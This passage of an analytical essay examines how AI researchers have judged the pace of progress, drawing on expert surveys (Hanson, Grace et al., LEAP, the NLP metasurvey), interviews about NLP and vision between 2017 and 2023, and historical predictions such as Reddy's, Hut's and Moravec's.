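Nine people answered the question about pace. The three who saw no change all answered in 2012, and the four who saw a speed-up all answered between 2014 and 2016. Different people answered each year, so this is only a hint that opinion was shifting. It fits the ImageNet and Switchboard records, in which errors began to fall faster between 2010 and 2015.

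### What 10 per cent in twenty years implies

Hanson estimated the time left until human-level AI (HLAI) by dividing the remaining distance by the speed of past progress. A subfield that covered 10 per cent of the way in twenty years moved half a percentage point a year, so it would need another 180 years for the remaining 90 points. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applies this method to all the answers he collected and gets a median of 372 years from 2020. A single answer of 5 per cent from 2012 gives the same number, because the whole distance would take 400 years, of which 20 had passed when Hanson asked and another 8 by 2020.

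The method assumes constant speed. Suppose instead that the speed of progress doubles every five years and always has. The gains in the four five-year periods of the past twenty years are then in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8. These gains add up to the 10 per cent, so the first period contributed a fifteenth of it, or about 0.7 percentage points.

| Period | Gain in points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 15 years ago | 0.7 | 0.7 |
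| 15 to 10 years ago | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 to 5 years ago | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| last 5 years | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| next 5 years | 10.7 | 20.7 |
| 5 to 10 years from now | 21.3 | 42.0 |
| 10 to 15 years from now | 42.7 | 84.7 |

The subfield reaches 100 per cent in a little over 16 years instead of 180. If the doubling started only today, from half a point a year, reaching 100 per cent would take about 23 years.

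An expert who says a subfield has come 5 per cent of the way instead of 10 adds 200 years to the forecast if the pace is constant, but only about five years if the pace doubles every five years. Whether the pace was changing therefore matters far more to the forecast than how far a subfield had come, but six of Hanson's fifteen or so respondents did not answer the question about pace. The five-year doubling time is hypothetical, as no respondent gave one.

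### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, put similar questions to a much larger group. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Of those asked to compare the two halves of their careers, 67 per cent said progress had been faster in the second half and 10 per cent said it had been faster in the first.

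The survey took place a year before the Transformer paper, so the Transformer cannot have influenced the answers. The typical respondent had worked in the field for six years, so the second half of their career began in about 2013, just after AlexNet. The answers fit a change of pace in the early 2010s, but few respondents had experienced the earlier pace for long enough to compare it with the new one.

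Some of them also answered a version of Hanson's question. It asked how far their area had come since they began working in it, as a share of the distance from that starting point to software that could match people at the area's tasks. AI Impacts extrapolated 107 of these answers in a straight line, leaving out areas that had already reached human level. It split the results by experience after Hanson pointed out in a February 2020 email that he had limited his own sample to people with at least twenty years in their field.

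| Time in the subfield | Answers | Median time to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |
| everyone | 107 | 36 years |

The eight longest-serving researchers, who are among the 38, are too few to give a reliable median, because one or two different answers could move it by decades. The gap between 24 and 86 years is more reliable.

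### Real speed-up or newcomers' enthusiasm

AI Impacts offers two explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, in which case a veteran's average includes many slow years that a newcomer never saw. Or less experienced researchers may overestimate how significant recent progress is.

The speed-up was at least partly real. Most respondents in every group that AI Impacts compared, including those with twenty years in the field, reported one. The experienced researchers did not have a newcomer's reasons to exaggerate. Records of test scores and compute also show faster growth from about 2010 to 2012.

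It probably does not account for the whole gap, though, as a rough calculation shows. If a researcher with twenty years in a subfield gave an answer that extrapolates to 142 years from 2020, adding the four years from 2016 to 2020 and the twenty already worked gives 166 years for the whole distance. This researcher must therefore have thought that the subfield had covered 20/166 of the distance, or 12 per cent, in those twenty years. For a colleague with five years' experience and a result of 24 years, the same calculation gives 5/33, or 15 per cent. Even if the subfield had made all its progress in the last five of the twenty years, the first researcher's estimate for those five years would be 12 per cent, still below the colleague's 15.

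Real respondents worked in many subfields and may not have been this typical. Still, acceleration alone could explain the gap only if there had been almost no progress before about 2011, but error rates in speech recognition had already fallen by more than half between 1995 and 2004.

The two invented researchers also gave nearly the same percentage, though one's period was four times as long as the other's. People may answer with a modest figure, such as 10 or 15 per cent, whatever the period. If so, extrapolation would make progress look slower for respondents who had worked in the field longer, even if everyone had the same opinion of the field. AI Impacts does not consider this possibility, and its published medians are not enough to rule it out.

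The median also varied with the subfield people named. It was 32 years for those who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole, and 44 for those who named something narrower, such as robotics. The difference is odd, because machines that matched people at machine learning in general should also have matched them in its parts. AI Impacts counts 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, which add up to more than the 107 it used, so at least one of these counts is wrong.

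When Grace and colleagues asked directly when human-level machines would arrive, they found no significant relation between the date a respondent gave and the number of years since he or she had started a doctorate. Veterans and newcomers disagreed about how far the field had come but expected it to reach human level at about the same time. Someone who thinks past progress was slow but expects human-level machines early must expect progress to speed up, so a veteran's low percentage is poor evidence that he or she expected the old pace to last.

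Of the respondents in Epoch AI's later *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 73 per cent had professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected human-level machines by 2030. The respondents resemble the newcomers of 2016, but Epoch AI describes their views as fairly common among people who work on AI safety, so ties to that community may explain their short timelines as much as being junior does.

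### Dates for human-level machines

The 2016 survey used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for human-level machines, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. A smaller group answered the same kind of question about the automation of every occupation.

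Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 and compared the results with those from 2016 and 2022 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, a fourth survey followed in December 2024 and its results came out in September 2026 (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of automating every occupation | Gap |
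|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the years of the Transformer, BERT and GPT-3, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved one year earlier. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* first put it 37 years away, in 2059, and a later correction to the code changed that to 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the 2017 Transformer paper or the scaling results of 2020 had changed researchers' expectations, the 2022 survey should have shown it.

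The predicted date could stay the same even if respondents thought progress was speeding up. Two-thirds of those surveyed in 2016 already thought it was, and anyone who expected the acceleration to continue had no reason to predict an earlier date when it did. The events of 2023 must have exceeded even those expectations. Most respondents that year again said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. The median respondent had five years of experience, so for them the second half began around 2021.

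People may remember recent work more vividly, which would lead them to report a speed-up in any year. Some answers are evidence against this. Three of Hanson's respondents saw no change over twenty years and two saw a slowdown, and 10 per cent of respondents to the 2016 survey said progress had been faster in the first half of their careers. But the large surveys began only in 2016, so they cannot show how most researchers would have answered in the slower years.

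The distribution also changed shape between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The median date for human-level machines moved earlier, but the date by which respondents gave them a 10 per cent chance of arriving moved later, from 2025 to 2027.

The respondents are not a representative sample of the field. The response rate was 21 per cent in 2016, 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in the latest round. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among the people from the original two. Senior researchers were harder to reach, and according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person on the mailing list. The December 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish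 less at the conferences it drew on.

In the 2023 survey, respondents' time in the field again had no significant effect on the date they expected, so the shortage of senior respondents probably did not change the result much.

The 2023 respondents also judged what had driven progress, by estimating how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of a given ingredient. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI most, and less research effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. The differences were modest, which counts against the idea that cheaper computing explains nearly everything. But unusually many people answered 0 or 100 per cent, and the survey team suspects that some misunderstood the question.

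### How much the wording matters

In the surveys, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 56 to 104 years after they could do every task. The two dates should match, since an occupation consists of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work, or employers adopting the technology, although the question asked only about feasibility.

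A small change in wording also has a large effect on the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which human-level machines would have a given probability of existing, and the other half gave the probability that they would exist by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first question implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while answers to the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

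Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations, and taking the median of the curves instead of the mean, moves the date for a 50 per cent chance to 2073. The combined forecast gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1 to 60 per cent. Adamczewski is confident that the published results should show this spread, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. News reports had mostly used the earlier date, which came from the questions about tasks.

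Answers also depend on the definition used. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey older than any of these, which set a lower bar by asking about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mixes up the definitions, attaching the older, easier one to the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey.

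Any one forecast is therefore close to meaningless without the wording of its question. Changes between surveys are more reliable, because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates moved earlier in 2023. Even the longer of that year's two answers for tasks, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The surveys described so far used a new sample each time. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has instead followed the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project with AI experts, superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public.

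Opinion in the earlier surveys may have moved only because different researchers replied. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by returning to the same people. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought a "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 per cent. But 74 per cent of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, so this was a small shift, unlike the jump of 2023.

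The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is later than one would expect from the surveys. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is easier than doing every task, because it leaves out physical work. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert's middle estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065.

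The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80 per cent chance of arrival, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the 50 and 75 per cent marks, or in about 2057. The calculation is rough, since the medians come from separate questions. The resulting date is still about fifteen years later than that of the December 2024 conference authors, although the panel used a less demanding definition.

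AI progress nearly reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey had closed. In April 2026 the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Another LEAP question gave respondents descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would one day choose each as the best match for reality. The Institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the chance that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55 per cent of the vote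 may have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The Institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The post's other complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. There was no option for a standstill. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

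### Belief in scaling

Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) what they think drives progress, which questions about dates do not reveal. They ran their survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about five months before ChatGPT. They published it as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the compute and data that might become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree. They split almost evenly on whether language problems would require built-in linguistic structure.

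Five years after the Transformer paper, most language researchers rejected the strong claim for scale and greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues accepted it. The claim was extreme, and someone could reject it while believing that larger models had produced most of the recent gains. But the result makes it hard to argue that the field as a whole had recognised a new era by 2020.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether current methods could produce AGI, which it defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). Of the respondents, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were sufficient, 26.2 per cent thought they might be, and 52.4 per cent thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary.

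The two polls asked about different goals, so they cannot show how far belief in scaling has grown. In the later poll, 23 people (22.3 per cent) said that AGI already existed, but only 20 considered current methods sufficient to reach it. At least three respondents therefore believed that AGI had arrived without being sure that existing methods could produce it.

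## Interviews with language researchers about the years 2017 to 2023

In two sets of interviews, researchers in NLP, the field that BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT affected first, explain what changed in their own work and in which year. Survey respondents give dates and probabilities but rarely get to explain such changes.

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. They asked how the field had looked at the start of each person's career, how it looked now, and whether the person would identify any "paradigm shifts", and in which years. Team members labelled passages by theme and agreed on a common list of labels. Someone who had not been present at an interview then applied the list to it, which makes it harder for interviewers to find only what they expected.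 To check that the changes people described had happened, the team counted citations and technical terms in papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research.

Quanta Magazine published its oral history in April 2025. Its 19 researchers speak under their own names, and nobody sorted their answers into categories for analysis. The writer spent four months on it and explained his aim in a newsletter post, *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (Curious For Living, 2025). He wanted "the personal stuff" instead of results, and to learn what it feels like to live through a paradigm shift. A writer with that aim will collect striking moments, so the oral history is good evidence of how particular people reacted but not of how common each reaction was.

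Neither group contains many long-serving researchers. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 18 academics, six of them late in their careers, and eight industry researchers whose career stage they do not report. Only one of the 26 worked outside the United States. Everyone had published at least three papers, and the academics all worked at research-intensive universities, so the sample leaves out people who gave up on the field. Quanta's group is a little more international, with researchers in Denmark, Britain, India and South Africa, but two of the 19 were still doctoral students in 2025 and cannot compare the new pace with the old one.

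### A cycle that repeats every few years

Researchers interviewed for the 2023 study described a pattern they had seen several times since the mid-1980s. After an important paper, many groups apply its method to one task after another, and it usually works. Interviewees called this "following the bandwagon" and "land grab stuff". One who had worked in computer vision compared the rush after BERT to the years after AlexNet, when every other paper seemed to adapt an ImageNet-trained network to a new data set. Such projects are quick and likely to succeed, and some people did them early in their careers as a hedge against riskier work, but most interviewees thought little of them.

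Eventually the easy applications run out. If a researcher adapts BERT to another task and gets high accuracy, nobody is surprised, and the result is hard to publish. Researchers then turn to the method's faults, such as bias, cost or the difficulty of explaining its answers. One interviewee called this period "stalled", while another thought it produced the more interesting research. Then somebody finds a new method, and the cycle starts again.

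Each cycle brings a burst of gains followed by a lull, and several cycles average out to nearly a straight line. This may explain why John Wentworth remembers waves while Raia Hadsell remembers a steady climb. The machine translation record, with its two jumps, has a similar pattern of bursts and lulls.

Interviewees disagreed about whether training ever larger models belonged to the cycle. Some saw scaling as the bandwagon phase of pre-training, the method of first training a model on large amounts of text. One called it "a reliable recipe" but "actually a bad way to achieve our goals", because researchers would still have to find a cheaper way to get the same performance. Another thought it very simple for anyone with the hardware. A minority thought this round was different. One of them said earlier attempts to scale had brought diminishing returns, whereas the new models showed "emergence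 in addition to scale". Another thought colleagues underestimated how much engineering a large model takes.

The two camps were partly judging different things. In the scaling experiments, increases in scale still brought diminishing returns in prediction, as they did when Google scaled up its n-gram models. The minority had in mind abilities such as attempting a new task from written instructions, which GPT-3 could do and no n-gram model of any size could.

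The usual lull did not come after 2023. Epoch AI's index rose faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Those models were trained with a new method, so the cycle may have continued without a lull.

Several interviewees felt that the latest cycle had changed the field more than earlier ones. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of the papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT, a share no other paper has approached in any year. One complained that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and abandons the rest.

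Shared software made research faster. One researcher remembered that their group used to spend about 90 per cent of its time reprogramming other people's methods. With common toolkits, students could get leading results within an hour of starting on a problem, and new students became productive in weeks instead of six months. The field had also grown, from 715 published authors in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. More people with better tools will produce results faster even if the methods are no better, so some of the speed that researchers noticed probably had little to do with the Transformer.

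### "Patient money" and the climb that followed

Senior and emeritus professors remembered a small field, centred on a few American institutions, in which everybody knew everybody. DARPA funded it with grants that required no results, which one professor called "patient money". Researchers showed off toy systems and judged them by how much they amazed spectators, as in "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." Statistical methods then drew in newcomers, and the field became so large that "nobody owned the first evers anymore". The Penn Treebank, a collection of text with parts of speech and sentence structure marked by hand, came out in 1993. Once researchers had reported the first scores on it, "the climb started".

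The professors remember funding that didn't demand quick results more fondly than the sponsors do. The sponsors turned to Charles Wayne's shared tests after too many inflated promises. Interviewees disagree about who introduced the tests. One credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics". Others named Wayne, who had started about fifteen years earlier. Both accounts may be right for different parts of the field, since evaluation sections spread through computational linguistics papers only during the 1990s.

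The researchers disagreed more sharply about whether the tests had done any good. Some regretted that ideas that did not score well immediately had lost funding, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others welcomed the change. One said that comparing scores "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and another said that measurement had freed the field from methods that people liked for their elegance but that performed poorly.

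The history of neural networks supports both sides. In the 1990s, a sponsor who went by test scores had no reason to fund them. But the same kind of test quickly ended the neglect when neural networks pulled ahead on telephone speech in 2011 and on ImageNet in 2012, because sceptics could not dismiss the results as a matter of taste. Shared tests probably delayed neural networks, then brought them back much faster than argument alone could have.

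By 2023 nearly all the interviewees found benchmarks increasingly inadequate, though many still thought them necessary. One said the immediate goal of a typical paper was to "get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table". People in industry complained that most academic tests did not resemble real tasks.

Models also mastered benchmarks faster. One researcher described part-of-speech tagging as a hill that the field had climbed for about 20 years, whereas models now "solved" a new benchmark within a few years or even months. The GLUE scores support this. The researcher's comparison is one of the clearest descriptions of the old pace by people who worked through it. However, a field with many more researchers would have mastered its benchmarks faster anyway.

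One interviewee said that 2020 was the year when "classification was solved", meaning the sorting of texts into categories. When the interviewers asked what "solved" meant, most people qualified their claims, saying that a data set could be solved but that a problem rarely or never could be.

### Four dates

The researchers Quanta interviewed describe their first encounters with four systems. The Transformer paper of 2017 impressed few of them. Ray Mooney, who directs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, found it "sort of interesting" but not an immediate breakthrough. He had not realised what the design could do with enough data, though he still considers it conceptually wrong for language. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers his research team asking that summer whether to look into Transformers and concluding that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Christopher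 Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, missed the paper at the time and still finds it "very understated".

Ellie Pavlick of Brown University heard Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author of "Attention Is All You Need", present the transformer at a Google workshop in New York. He stressed that its design drew on little insight about language and that it worked well anyway. The audience was already wary of neural networks and, she recalls, concluded that "this is all just hacks".

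The exception is Nazneen Rajani, then a doctoral student of Mooney's. She remembers a lively discussion of the paper in Mooney's reading group, where he was unimpressed but the students thought it looked like a turning point.

BERT changed researchers' daily work within months of its release in October 2018. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, recalls her group deciding they had to work on BERT because everyone else was. Julian Michael, a doctoral student at the time, says "so many projects were dropped on the floor", and that benchmark scores then rose much faster than anyone had expected.

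While checking the results that people submitted to a benchmark's leaderboard, Sam Bowman noticed that more and more of the gains came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that Transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs, but he came to think that scale was the main input.

GPT-3 followed in 2020. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could use it to reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and calls the experience a "career-existential crisis". Potts gave the model logic questions to show his group that it had only memorised its answers, but after several attempts he had to admit that it was "much more than a party trick". Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, judged GPT-2 to be near zero on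 common-sense knowledge and GPT-3 "about two-thirds good".

Many researchers were still unconvinced by scaling in 2022. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, filled in that year's survey of the NLP community at his first conference, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought that the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence were "nutcases".

Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, met about a week after ChatGPT's release, and he heard someone ask whether it would be the last NLP conference. McCoy points out that rivals had often made a single project pointless, but that ChatGPT made entire types of research pointless.

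Callison-Burch says he was prepared for ChatGPT because he had been through the same shock with GPT-3. His case suggests that people date the change by when they could try a system themselves. In 2017 there was only a paper about translation to read. Any researcher could download BERT, and anyone could use ChatGPT, but at first only people with early access could use GPT-3. Dugan remembers it as a secret that he shared by bringing people over to his laptop.

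Few of these people experienced 2017 as a turning point. Llion Jones, who helped invent the Transformer, remembers it as an abrupt break, but most learned only later that the Transformer paper had mattered. Someone who now remembers slow progress "until 2017" may be attaching the paper's date to a change they noticed in 2018, 2020 or 2022.

Citation counts fit the later dates given in the interviews. In 2021, 27 per cent of ACL Anthology papers cited "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), and many more cited BERT. However, researchers tend to cite the system they use rather than the design it is based on.

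Hindsight may also have shaped the researchers' stories of missing the Transformer's importance. All 19 knew how things had turned out when they spoke, and having dismissed the Transformer now makes a good anecdote. Quanta's 2019 article on BERT does offer some support for their accounts, because it never used the phrase "large language model".

The researchers disagree about whether a paradigm shift took place. Rogers sees none, because the principle of learning from a large amount of text and applying the result elsewhere goes back at least to the word-embedding methods of 2013. Potts thinks a sign of a shift is that people stop asking questions that used to seem important. He used to work on whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, and now finds the field occupied with generating text. He places that change in the five years before he spoke, from about 2020.

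### Checking memories of ChatGPT against papers

ChatGPT came out the month Gururaja and colleagues began interviewing, and GPT-4 came out before they finished. Their interviewees often mentioned both. A study of papers avoids the influence of these releases on interviewees' answers. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched 7,650 papers from ten major NLP conferences between 2020 and 2023 for mentions of language models. The table gives their results for EMNLP, which allows a year-by-year comparison.

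| EMNLP conference | Papers | Papers mentioning language models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 750 | 337 | 45% |
| 2021 | 846 | 454 | 54% |
| 2022 | 827 | 571 | 69% |
| 2023 | 1,047 | 877 | 84% |

The share of papers on the topic rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced any of them, and by another 15 points the following year. The topic was clearly taking over the field before the release that people remember as an asteroid strike, although a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, which leaves less room for a late jump.

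Other measures changed more abruptly. Until 2021 the average number of mentions per paper grew only as fast as the share of papers with any mentions. From 2022 it grew faster, and by EMNLP 2023 it was about 2.7 times what the growth in that share would account for. BERT and its descendants made up 55 per cent of all model mentions at EMNLP 2020 but 25 per cent three years later, when the GPT family made up 30 per cent. ChatGPT thus changed which models researchers discussed and how much they discussed them, but the field had already turned to language models.

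### Vision, robotics and speech

In interviews, computer vision researchers date the break earlier. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a French vision researcher on the 2012 session where Hinton's student presented AlexNet. The researcher said the field's leading figures were "all floored" to see "ten years of intelligence, fine-tuning, and sophistication" become obsolete. The interview took place in March 2018, months before BERT, so later language models cannot have influenced the account.

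Six years later, the speaker puts AlexNet's error rate at 17 per cent and its rivals' at 27, which is close to the official gap, but exaggerates the youth of the graduate student who presented it, giving an age of about 17.

Roy Davies, another vision researcher, gave a similar date in an interview with Computer Vision News in February 2018. He described the people who kept working on neural networks after the 1990s as "a sort of underground movement". He said the networks re-emerged in about 2010 and had far exceeded expectations by 2012 to 2015.

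Su and Crandall (2021), in *The Affective Growth of Computer Vision*, asked 56 academics and professionals to write a true story about an event in the field's recent changes that had affected them emotionally. One wrote of a "tough and hopeless time…before 2012", when there was only incremental progress. This closely resembles the usual recollections of slow, small gains, except for the year. Another described getting results 10 to 20 per cent better than the previous model's within thirty minutes. Asking for an emotional event favours dramatic stories, and people who noticed no great change had little reason to reply.

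Of the teams that studied vision, Goree, Appleby and colleagues (2022) interviewed the most long-serving researchers and took the most care over their recollections. For *Attention is All They Need*, they interviewed twelve veterans of vision, graphics and visualisation between March and August 2022, before ChatGPT. Eight had worked in research for at least 20 years since their doctorates. The interviewers had each one talk through a particular early paper of theirs, to keep them from theorising about their own careers.

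One researcher recalled that in 1999 authors could show sample results and let the reviewers "just eyeball the images". Another said that numerical evaluation was still at an early stage in 2003. Tables of scores became standard after AlexNet. About 75 per cent of papers at the main vision conference had a table in 2013, and 95 per cent did in 2021. One veteran now puts less effort into each paper, because the field moves faster and a paper may be obsolete within a year. The interviewers warn that their sample includes only people who stayed in the field and agreed to talk.

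Comparable interviews in robotics and speech are older. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society describes a project to record the field's first 50 years, starting with the factory robot of 1961. In *Robotics narratives and networks* (2013), published four years before the Transformer paper, Milojević and Šabanović were planning an archive of the project's interviews. For speech, Saras Institute's *Interview List* includes Frederick Jelinek, James Baker and other pioneers. Jelinek was interviewed in March 2005 and Baker in December 2006, when hidden Markov models still led the field. Their recordings could show how the pace of progress felt to researchers who had not experienced a faster one, but the Saras Institute has not transcribed either of them.

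## Old predictions compared with what happened

People's memories change with hindsight, but anyone can check a dated prediction. The prediction also shows how fast its author thought the field was moving.

### Speech and Go before 2017

In 1976 Raj Reddy, whose group at Carnegie Mellon University built the Hearsay and Harpy recognisers, predicted that a $20,000 system would recognise connected speech (speech without pauses between words) within ten years. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, he and his co-authors concede that it took longer. His group's Sphinx, a laboratory system from 1987, was the first program to recognise speech from people it had no recordings of. Dictation programs with a practically unlimited vocabulary reached desktop computers in the late 1990s. If those count as meeting the goal, Reddy's date was about ten years too early. His price was far too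 high, since phones now recognise connected speech for free.

By 2014 Reddy was allowing more time. In an article that year, he, James Baker and Xuedong Huang predicted that speech recognition would match or exceed human recognition in everyday situations within forty years. Two years later Huang announced that Microsoft's program had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard. He belonged to the team, but the timing surprised him. Under the Language Log post about the result, he wrote, "I personally didn't believe we could have reached Human Parity this year!" The result did not settle the forty-year forecast, because everyday speech is harder to recognize than Switchboard calls.

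In the 1980s, Geoffrey Pullum judged that transcribing connected speech would take forty or fifty years. He considered understanding typed sentences far easier and expected a usable product for it within a decade. Transcription took about thirty years. If ChatGPT counts as the first product that understood typed sentences in general, his second forecast was at least twenty years too early. In 1994, Levinson also put human-level speech recognition forty to fifty years away, so the pessimists' estimate of the time remaining had not shrunk in about a decade.

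In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go (quoted by Thompson and colleagues). AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen years later.

Hut's guess of a century was reasonable for anyone who expected Go programs to work like chess programs. After each player has moved once, Go has about 325 times as many possible positions as chess. After six moves each, it has 325^6, or about 10^15, times as many. The computing power of chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year, and at that rate a 10^15-fold increase takes 108 years. AlphaGo avoided examining nearly all of those positions because its networks picked out the promising moves. It needed roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, an increase that takes thirteen years if power doubles every year. Whether or not Hut reasoned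 this way, his forecast failed mainly because the method changed.

### Moravec's forecasts

Hans Moravec several times revised his forecast of when computers would have the power of a human brain, and he listed the versions himself in 2004.

| Forecast made | Operations a second needed | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | in about 10 years |
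| end of the 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer, with the effort weapons laboratories spent | in about 20 years |
| mid-1980s | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

He based the first forecast on the price of transistors, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. Intel had begun to sell single-chip computers, and he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could connect a million of them. Researchers would develop the programs on the machine as it grew.

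Each later forecast assumed that sponsors would pay less, which explains much of the delay. Between the last two forecasts, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold and cut the assumed price of the machine tenfold, so he needed a hundred times more computing per dollar. The date stayed near 2030 because computing prices had begun to fall faster.

The hardware forecasts were good. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second in 1997, though only for chess, and several supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second in the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The graphics card that Nvidia launched for home computers in 2025 at about $2,000 performs roughly 100 trillion simple operations a second, so the last forecast looks nearly right too.

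Moravec was wrong about who would pay and what they would pay for. He had estimated how fast a brain works, not how much calculation it takes to train a program. At his estimate of 100 trillion operations a second, the training run for xAI's Grok 4 would last about 160,000 years. Leading companies built their models by spending enormous sums on training, much as he had proposed in 1974 and given up hoping for by 1980. His "few billion dollars" is less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter.

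### Which predictions people remember

Thompson and colleagues quote Hut because he was wrong, and Pullum and Huang wrote their comments because the result had surprised them. Anyone who had expected a computer to win at Go by about 2015 had no reason to write such a comment. By 2018, AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), but people quote only a few of them.

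Famous failed predictions cannot show whether researchers as a group expected too much or too little. Surveys are better evidence because the organisers record every answer before anyone knows the outcome.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

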